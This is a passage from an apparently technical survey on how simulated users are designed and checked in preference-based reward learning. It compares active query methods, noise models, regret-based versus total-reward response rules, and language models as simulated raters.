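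Results varied a good deal between tasks. When questions were chosen by disagreement, PreferenceEKF did as well as or better than the other learners on most tasks but very badly on two, a pen-twirling task and a maze, which account for much of its poor average.

This explanation assumes that the simulated users made logistic errors, but the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text describes answers sampled from the logistic rule. An appendix on implementation gives β = 7 and an error rate of 5–15%, and another appendix puts the share of flipped answers at 5–10%. But according to the appendix that introduces a test with human labels, the main experiments used an oracle that always preferred the higher-reward segment. The logistic account is more likely, since the paper gives specific settings for it and the researchers chose PreferenceEKF's noise setting to allow for wrong answers.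 Their published code could settle this.

Whether the simulated user makes mistakes affects how we read the scores. If rewards follow a bell curve and 5–15% of the answers are wrong, even a learner given the true reward and β would have a log-likelihood of only about −0.12 to −0.34, so a score of −0.25 could be close to the best possible. With an oracle, the best possible score is close to zero, so −0.25 would leave much still to learn. The success of information gain would also be more surprising with an oracle, because avoiding close questions has no benefit if the user never gets them wrong.

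The tests also included harder data. In three tasks where the learner saw images, PreferenceEKF did better overall with active questions, though the order varied by task. In three tasks with real robot arms, stored labels replaced the response model. Each query paired a successful attempt with a failed one, and the success counted as preferred. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did best on these robot tasks. These labels remove the need to guess a β, but they also exclude comparisons between two successes or two failures, which are often the close ones.

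### Choosing questions while the robot is learning

In *B-Pref*, the pool of segments changes as the robot improves. Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing queries on Quadruped, the four-legged walking task, with ten runs of the PEBBLE algorithm for each:

- uniform random selection
- disagreement among three reward models
- entropy of the predicted answer
- coverage, which spreads the queries as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour
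- two hybrids, which shortlist queries by disagreement or entropy and then spread them out

Disagreement and entropy produced the best robots. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to run.

Entropy did well here but poorly in the study by Zhou and Biyik. One test scored the trained robot, while the other scored predictions of held-out answers. PEBBLE also asks many questions at once, and its robot generates new segments throughout training. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

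The type of teacher could matter too. Lee and colleagues examined runs with the Equal teacher, which never errs and labels close pairs as ties. Disagreement and entropy drew more ties than the other methods, as expected of functions that favor close pairs, but still led to higher returns. The researchers think uncertain queries are informative enough to make up for the ties. But the extra ties may themselves have helped, since the Equal teacher was more useful than an oracle on this same task. A Stoc teacher would have given near-random answers to many of those close pairs instead of calling them ties.

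Changing when the program asks its questions made little difference on most tasks with an oracle. The program either started with twice as many questions per session and then asked fewer, or started with half as many and then asked more.

### When the user does not fit the model

The simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* deliberately break the learner's assumptions. The motivating case is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Each simulated agent answers between 5 and 50 comparisons of cases with 3 to 15 features. The study compares random questions with two active methods, one that picks the pair closest to the boundary between predicted answers and a Bayesian one that uses information gain. A linear classifier then learns from the answers in the same way for all three methods, so any difference in accuracy comes from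 the questions. Each result averages 50 agents, with accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out comparisons.

In one set of tests, the agent's preference weights change once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. The agent might start to give weight only to its most important feature, or switch to an unrelated set of weights. Before the change, both active methods did better than random selection. With five features and an early change to a single feature, the Bayesian method was ahead of random selection again within ten more questions. After a switch to unrelated weights, this took up to 20 questions. With ten features, both active methods often did no better than random selection after the change, and sometimes did worse.

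An active learner is vulnerable here because it has used its early questions to make fine distinctions between weights that no longer apply. Random questions are less specialized, so more of them remain useful. The study suggests counting recent answers more heavily, but a designer would need to know roughly when and how much people change their minds.

**Rewards that don't fit the learner's model.** Some simulated agents decided by a few if-then rules, which the learner's weighted sum of features cannot represent. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly better than random selection after 30 questions. With few features, both active methods were about equal to random selection or worse. Other agents used interactions between features, such as giving a patient's dependents more weight if the patient is young. Active selection still helped when there were few interactions. When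 agents relied on features that the learner could not see, the advantage of active selection shrank as the number of hidden features grew. Better questions can help the learner find the best weighted sum, but that is of limited use if no weighted sum describes the agent.

### When every question is expensive

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people who use assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The program chooses the device's control settings, but the user cares about the outcome, such as how tiring it is to walk. Each person responds differently, so the program finds out what a setting does only after the user has tried it. It has to learn how settings affect outcomes while also learning which outcomes the user prefers.

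The researchers simulated 30 users, each with eight settings, eight outcomes and a randomly drawn, smoothly curved reward. In every round, the user tried a new setting and compared it with the previous one. The researchers tested three ways of choosing the new setting: at random, by information gain (which they call mutual information), and by their own method, Boundary Lookahead. Boundary Lookahead uses a group of settings that the user might like about as much as the current one. It picks the trial that should most reduce the learner's uncertainty about how the user would judge that whole group.

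The table shows how many questions each method needed before the learner mispredicted only 10% of held-out preferences. The hours are based on two minutes per trial.

| Method | Questions | Hours of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 14 |

Active selection saved a great deal of time, but 14 hours is still a long time for one person to spend answering questions. Much of that time went into very fine distinctions. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, the test gave equal weight to four levels of difficulty, the hardest with gaps of only 0.02 to 0.04. When the test included only gaps of at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions, or less than two hours. The number of questions depended far more on the choice of test pairs than on the choice of method.

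Information gain did not always beat random selection. It needed more questions when the number of outcomes was largest and when the test contained only the easiest pairs. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, information gain tends to choose questions from regions where the learner has little data and its candidate rewards differ only because they extrapolate differently.

The task may partly explain why information gain performed weakly. The version tested scores each setting by its single most likely outcome, so if that prediction is wrong, the user compares something other than what was scored. A program that shows recorded trajectories has the features of both options in advance, so the weakness may not carry over to ordinary trajectory queries.

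The learner's reward model also affected accuracy. When Boundary Lookahead chose the questions, the error of a learner that modelled reward as a weighted sum levelled off above 10%, because the simulated users had nonlinear rewards.

### Why noise can cut either way

In the simulations by Park and Collins, every method needed more questions as noise increased, but active selection saved a larger percentage of questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* reports that one kind of noise left the Bayesian method's advantage intact and another almost eliminated it.

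The table of information gains helps explain the difference. Suppose half the queries in a pool have gaps of +4 and −4 under the two hypotheses, and the other half have gaps of +0.1 and −0.1. With a logistic user at β = 1, an active learner picks an easy query and gains 0.87 bits, while a random choice gains 0.44 on average. With an oracle, both gain 1 bit, and with a user who slips one time in ten, both gain 0.53. Active selection therefore gains about twice as much as random choice with the logistic user, but no more than random choice with the other two. Noise increases the advantage of active selection when the learner can reduce the noise by asking different questions.

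Park and Collins simulated users whose wrong answers a learner could mostly avoid by asking about options with clearly different rewards. The users saw each reward with a small Gaussian error, so they picked the worse option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, 8% at 0.04 and almost never at 0.16. The learner assumed that choices followed a logistic curve, which is close enough, and estimated β from the answers. The simulation also included errors in carrying out the settings and measuring the outcomes, so wrong answers may not account for the whole effect.

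The moral simulations include similar noise, a Gaussian error added to the reward gap. The Bayesian method still outperformed random selection when this error was large, though at a standard deviation of 2 it did so only after about 20 questions. The other active method lost its advantage as the noise grew. It selects pairs near the predicted boundary, where an agent with this noise is least reliable.

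In the second kind, the agent draws new weights before each answer from a normal distribution centered on its usual ones, with variance σ²/n for each of its n features. If x is the difference between the features of two options, the resulting error in the reward gap has standard deviation σ|x|/√n. Doubling x doubles both the gap and the error, so an active learner cannot get more reliable answers by showing options that are further apart. Both active methods did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level.

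The two kinds of noise also differ in amount, even at the same σ. With five features spread evenly from 1 to 10, a typical agent with σ = 1 would get about 6% of random pairs wrong under the first kind and 21% under the second. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the amount of noise. Matching the error rates would show how much of the contrast comes from the form of the noise.

Noise can also hurt an active learner more than one that chooses questions at random, because a wrong answer affects which questions the active learner chooses next. For instance, if the learner assumes too high a β, a single wrong answer can nearly rule out the true weights. Its next questions may then distinguish only between wrong candidates, whereas random questions would keep testing the ones that were nearly ruled out. But a few wrong answers can help a learner that has settled too early on a mediocre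 behaviour, as they did for Dueling Posterior Sampling in RiverSwim.

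## How simulated users compare with people

When the simulator generates answers with the same formula the learner uses as its likelihood, testing cannot detect that the formula is wrong about people, because the learner would score equally well even if no real person answered that way.

Systematic errors matter most, because random ones tend to average out. Suppose the cup robot's user watches recordings that make near misses look safer than they are, and therefore gives closeness half its proper weight. The user's answers then follow the weights (0.6, −0.4) instead of (0.6, −0.8). A learner that doesn't model this error will converge to the direction of (0.6, −0.4), which has an alignment of 0.94 with the true weights, and more answers will only increase its confidence in that direction. In a matched test, the same learner's alignment would approach 1.

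### What a matched test is good for

Matched tests are still worth running before recruiting participants. If a method learns slowly even from simulated users who fit its assumptions, a better model of people won't fix it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) used matched tests to examine how well learning could work if people followed a given response model exactly.

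When simulated users follow the response model that the learner assumes, the learner's score is not a reliable forecast of how it will perform with people. A more informative design tests the same learner on both matched and mismatched users. The difference between the two scores shows how much that particular mismatch reduces performance. *B-Pref* partly follows this design, testing one logistic learner on six simulated teachers.

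### When the learner has the wrong model of a person

Much of the research on incorrect human models uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with eight departures from rational planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulation partly because an experimenter cannot choose which biases a volunteer has.

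A learner that treated these demonstrators as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its starting belief, because a wrong model can make the learner confident in a wrong reward. In one small grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The learner assumed the demonstrator had considered both and concluded that the nearby reward was almost as large.

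In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random noise. A learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

A biased simulated user can even be easier to learn from than a flawless one if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, which gave the learner about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right reward.

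Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In their counterexample, a demonstrator matches the assumed model almost everywhere but, under certain rewards, is a billion times more likely than expected to choose from one very narrow range of actions. If the recorded action falls in that range, the learner can infer a completely wrong reward, even though the assumed and actual models differ very little overall.

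The proof requires continuous actions, where a narrow range of actions can have a negligible probability. This approach is more limited for choices between two options, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half.

Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average difference between the true and assumed behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. c measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak as the parameters change. If c is fixed, halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

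The theorem requires c to be above zero for every possible observation, but a single comparison cannot satisfy this condition when there are several weights. For instance, the answer about trajectories A and B has the same probability whatever the weight on closeness, so its likelihood is flat in that direction. A version of the theorem for comparisons would have to apply to a set of queries that together provide information about every weight.

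The experiments supported the reassuring result. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the simulated demonstrator. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. Many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and gave the learner models progressively closer to that program. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the test used one imitation of ten people, and the learner had to infer only one number.

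Other errors concern what the person could see or choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that overlooks this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and moves its belief towards the opposite of the true reward. Comparison queries help by showing both options on the screen, but a viewer who missed the end of one clip, like the shopper, can't properly judge one of the options.

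A learner can also be wrong about the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses learning from comparisons when the learner has to estimate hidden parts of the environment. Errors in these estimates add a term to the reward error, separate from the usual term due to having few answers. More answers reduce the usual term, but they don't correct a faulty model of the environment.

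### Sliders in simulation and with people

The slider project by Wilde and colleagues allows a direct comparison because the team tested both simulated and real users. Their main simulations set the slider noise at σ = 0.1. Before the user studies, they asked three people 30 random questions each, 20 with a slider and 10 with three possible answers. They fitted the learner to 20 of each person's answers at noise levels from 0.05 to 1 and checked how well it predicted the other ten. Predictions were best at σ = 0.35.

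If a user without noise would put the slider at 0.2, the noisy user leans towards the wrong trajectory about 2% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 28% at σ = 0.35, ignoring the rounding to slider steps. The fitted value also includes the effects of anything else the formula gets wrong, such as missing features or uneven use of the scale. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that such a high estimate suggests their user model may be inaccurate.

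The two user studies had 18 and 14 participants, who trained a robot arm to serve a drink. Participants first wrote down what they wanted for each of five factors, such as the choice of drink and the speed. Writing this down probably made them more consistent than ordinary users. They answered ten questions per method. The program then showed them whichever of 120 trajectories scored highest under the learned reward, and they rated it from 1 to 5. They also answered ten further slider questions to test how well the program predicted their answers.

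| Study | Answers and questions | Prediction score (log-likelihood) | Rating of final behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 people | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Three answers, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people | Three answers, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

Sliders improved prediction in both studies, and active questions improved it in the first (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The final behaviours did not differ reliably between sliders and three answers, though with random questions the three-answer version had the higher average rating. Active questions raised the rating of slider-trained behaviour from 3.6 to 4.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

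There were signs of this pattern in the simulations, where sliders improved alignment but both kinds of answer led to nearly the best available behaviour. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions were enough to find a good trajectory in the drink task, so a harder task might show a clearer difference between the methods.

The simulations matched the human results less closely on prediction. At σ = 0.3, close to the value fitted to people, simulated sliders and three-answer questions gave nearly the same prediction scores. With people, the scores differed by 15 to 17 points.

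The simulator's rule for ties may be part of the reason. A simulated three-answer user answers "About Equal" unless the gap is fairly large. If real people name a winner for much smaller gaps, the learner may model them as exaggerating small differences, and then predict extreme slider positions that they don't choose. This cannot happen in simulation, because the simulated user and the learner share the rule.

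The absolute scores also suggest a poor fit. If the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, a program that assigned equal probability to each of the slider's 21 positions would score −30.4 on ten questions. The best learners scored barely above that. Those with three-answer data scored far below it, so they must have made some confident but wrong predictions.

Testing only on slider questions could have favoured the slider. Wilde and colleagues therefore repeated the first study's analysis with three slider and three three-answer questions, and the slider still did better. The advantage of active over random slider questions was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.098), although this test used fewer questions.

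Participants found the three-answer questions easier, rating them 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in the two studies, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider. They did not find the slider more expressive. A simulated user answers either kind of question without effort, so no simulation could have predicted the difference in ease.

### Answers from a crowd

Zhou and Biyik also tested their five learners on human answers, using crowd-sourced labels from an existing public dataset. They ran the same 12 tasks with five seeds each. No learner predicted the human answers well, and active questions did not beat random ones for any of the five. With simulated answers, active questions had clearly helped three of the five learners. The paper presents the human results only as learning curves.

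Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the labels came from many people with different preferences, whereas their method is designed for one person. Disagreement would lower the best possible score. If 70% of raters prefer one segment in a typical pair, even a model that predicts this split exactly gets a log-likelihood of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for guessing. Disagreement would also weaken active selection, because when raters differ on what is rewarding, a learner cannot avoid disagreement by asking about larger reward gaps.

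Their learner's belief about the reward weights has a single peak, and they suggest that methods allowing several peaks might help. That alone may not be enough, because a belief with several peaks can represent uncertainty about which single reward is right, but the people in a crowd have different rewards. With enough pooled answers, the belief will usually concentrate on one compromise reward.

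Pooled pairs may not even contain the information needed to separate the raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. A small example shows the problem:

- In the first crowd, half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- In the second crowd, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

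Everyone in the first crowd ranks B in the middle and everyone in the second ranks A in the middle, but every pair splits 50–50 in both crowds. Researchers could tell the crowds apart by asking each person to rank all three options, or by asking each person about several pairs and recording who gave which answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the single score learned from pooled comparisons depends on how the researcher sampled the raters and combined their judgments. Describing that score as what "people" want is therefore risky.

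Disagreement could explain Zhou and Biyik's result, but the raters could also have been careless or judged the short clips by something other than the total reward within them. Giving the same pairs to several raters, and training a separate model on each of the most prolific raters' answers, would help distinguish these causes.

### What people may be comparing

Most simulators for short segments assume that people compare the total reward earned in each segment, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. If S is a segment's partial return, the gap in the logistic rule (here with β = 1) is S_A − S_B.

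Their alternative is that people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. Here it is a property of a segment, unlike the regret used to score a learned reward. Let V be the most reward the robot could still expect to earn from a given position. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [S + V(end)].

The gap in the logistic rule is then regret_B − regret_A, so the user tends to pick the segment with less regret.

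Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, and all three clips below start six steps from it. In one, the robot walks away from the destination but picks up a coin worth 1 point.

| Two-step segment | Total reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Away from it | −2 | −6 | −8 | 4 |
| Away from it, with the coin | −1 | −6 | −8 | 3 |

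A user who compares total reward is indifferent between the direct route and the plain detour, and picks the coin detour over the direct route 73% of the time. A user who compares regret picks the direct route over the plain detour 98% of the time and over the coin detour 95% of the time.

To see which rule fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They expressed rewards as dollars, so they knew what the participants were supposed to want. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

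The average prediction loss, for which lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret fitted better than total reward, but neither fitted closely, since even a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%. Ties account for some of the loss, because the loss for an answer of "same" is at least 0.69 under either rule. When the researchers held the difference in total reward constant, the values of the start and end positions still correlated with people's choices (by at least 0.3). A simulator that uses only total reward omits this influence.

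The choice of rule also affected the learned rewards. With about 18 to 90 human answers, the learner that assumed regret found near-optimal behaviour more often than the one that assumed total reward. With about 180 or more, both always found it. The researchers had even collected some of the pairs solely to help the total-reward learner, because without them it did worse than a robot acting at random.

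In simulations on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, each learner received answers generated by the rule it assumed. The learner that assumed regret did better at every dataset size, with and without noise. The simulations show that answers based on regret are more informative, but they can't show that people use regret.

One reason is that a total-reward user's answers may not show what the robot should do. If we add 2 points to every step in the delivery example, each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Segments of equal length all gain the same amount, so a total-reward user's answers don't change. But a robot trained on the new reward would avoid the destination to keep earning points. A regret user's answers would change, because walking towards the destination would no longer be the best behaviour.

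The two rules give the same preferences for complete trajectories if they start in the same place and actions have predictable results, because no future reward remains at the end. The distinction therefore matters less for the cup robot's full paths than for the short segments in *B-Pref*. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has its simulated users compare whole trajectories instead of labelling short segments by total reward.

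The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognize the best behaviour when they see it. Someone who has never flown a drone may not know whether a manoeuvre was optimal. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate rule that includes expected future reward but only requires the person to understand how the robot they are watching is likely to continue.

When results are partly random, it also matters whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, is a poor decision with a good outcome. The regret rule removes the effect of luck by comparing each action's expected value with that of the best action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats judging by outcomes as a separate rule called the change in expected return, S + V(end) − V(start).

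They then tried to change how people answer, without changing what people wanted:

- Showing participants the total reward or regret of each segment made their answers follow the chosen rule closely. This is impractical in real use, because it requires knowing the reward in advance.
- Training participants to use a rule also worked well. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, however, the effect disappeared for one of the rules, possibly because of fatigue.
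- Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some rules in some settings.

A response model that fits people in one study may therefore fit less well if the instructions or the question change. A simulator describes people using a particular interface, so researchers who copy its settings into a new study should check whether the new interface is similar.

### Language models as raters

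A language model can replace the formula that produces the answers. The researcher describes what the simulated person wants, shows the model two options in words or images, and asks which is better. The researcher can then simulate preferences that nobody has written as an equation, and test whether the wording of a question affects the answers. But with no β to set, the researcher no longer controls the errors, and the model may misread the description in ways that are hard to notice.

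Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used Gemini 3 as a rater in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. Their method, EARS, works as follows:

1. Two copies of the language model, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features.
2. The program invents trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from a plausible range.
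3. It selects the pair on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most, considering only pairs that differ in at most two features, to make the comparison easier.
4. The language model reads a written account of the goals and picks one of the pair.
5. The program looks for weights that agree with all the answers so far.

The rewards learned this way matched the true reward better than those the language model wrote directly from the same description. Even a very detailed description often did not improve the directly written rewards. The model's comparisons therefore gave the program information that was missing from the rewards the model wrote.

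In this setting, the researchers assume that the language model answers without noise, arguing that the logistic rule was developed for people. This is a strong assumption, because if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no weights can fit all three answers. A response model that allows for some mistakes would be safer.

These experiments test whether a language model can apply a written goal, since the researchers compare the result with a known reward. No person labelled the pairs, so the experiments don't test whether the model answers as people would. A model that follows instructions perfectly would be a poor simulation of someone who gets distracted. A model that makes many mistakes, as Li and colleagues' vision-language teacher did, may not make the same ones as people.

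Percentage agreement with people can mislead as a measure of how well a language model simulates a rater. For example, when the logistic user with β = 5 compares random pairs from a pool with a standard deviation of one, an oracle with the same weights agrees with this user on about 92% of pairs. An exact copy of the user, which makes independent errors according to the same formula, agrees on only about 89%. The oracle agrees more often because it adds no errors of its own, although the copy is by definition the better simulation.

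It is more informative to ask several people about the same pairs and check whether the language model's answers vary where people disagree. If people split 60–40 on a pair, a realistic simulated rater should also give both answers when sampled repeatedly. A model that always gives the majority answer may be useful for labelling data, but it will make an active learner's task look too easy.

### Checking a simulator against people

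Pilot data can help a researcher choose the amount of noise and the response rule. Wilde and colleagues used their pilot to adjust σ within one formula. Knox and colleagues compared two formulas on held-out answers, after choosing the best reward scale for each. A researcher could combine these approaches by fitting several rules to the same answers and keeping the one that best predicts new answers. The pilot should use the same instructions and question wording as the final study.

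A small pilot study can give a rough estimate of the noise level, but it may be too small to distinguish one kind of error from another. For example, the Mistake teacher and the logistic user with β = 2.8 differ clearly only on easy questions such as A or C, where their error rates are 10% and 2.6%. With 100 answers to questions that easy, a researcher who chooses the Mistake teacher after six or more errors and the logistic user otherwise will be right about 95% of the time. With 20 answers, the expected error counts are 2 and 0.5, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

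Researchers don't know the reward gaps for real people, but some pairs are easy for almost anyone to judge. If two paths are equally fast and only one scrapes the wall, nearly every wrong choice will be a slip.

As with ratings, repeating a few questions later in the session helps identify other causes. Suppose 35% of all answers favour B over A. If individuals change their answers when the question is repeated, the simulator needs more noise, but if the same 35% of people choose B every time, it needs users with different weights.

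The final check is to compare the methods again under several plausible simulators. Suppose method X has an alignment of 0.95 and method Y 0.92 when the simulated users answer according to the likelihood the learner assumes. If X falls to 0.83 and Y to 0.90 when the users answer by regret, the choice between them depends on how people judge segments. Averaging the scores over the two simulators would hide this dependence.

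A short user study can then focus on questions where the simulators predict different answers. For example, if ten people compared the delivery robot's direct route with its coin detour, about seven would choose the detour under the total-reward rule, but probably one or none would under the regret rule.
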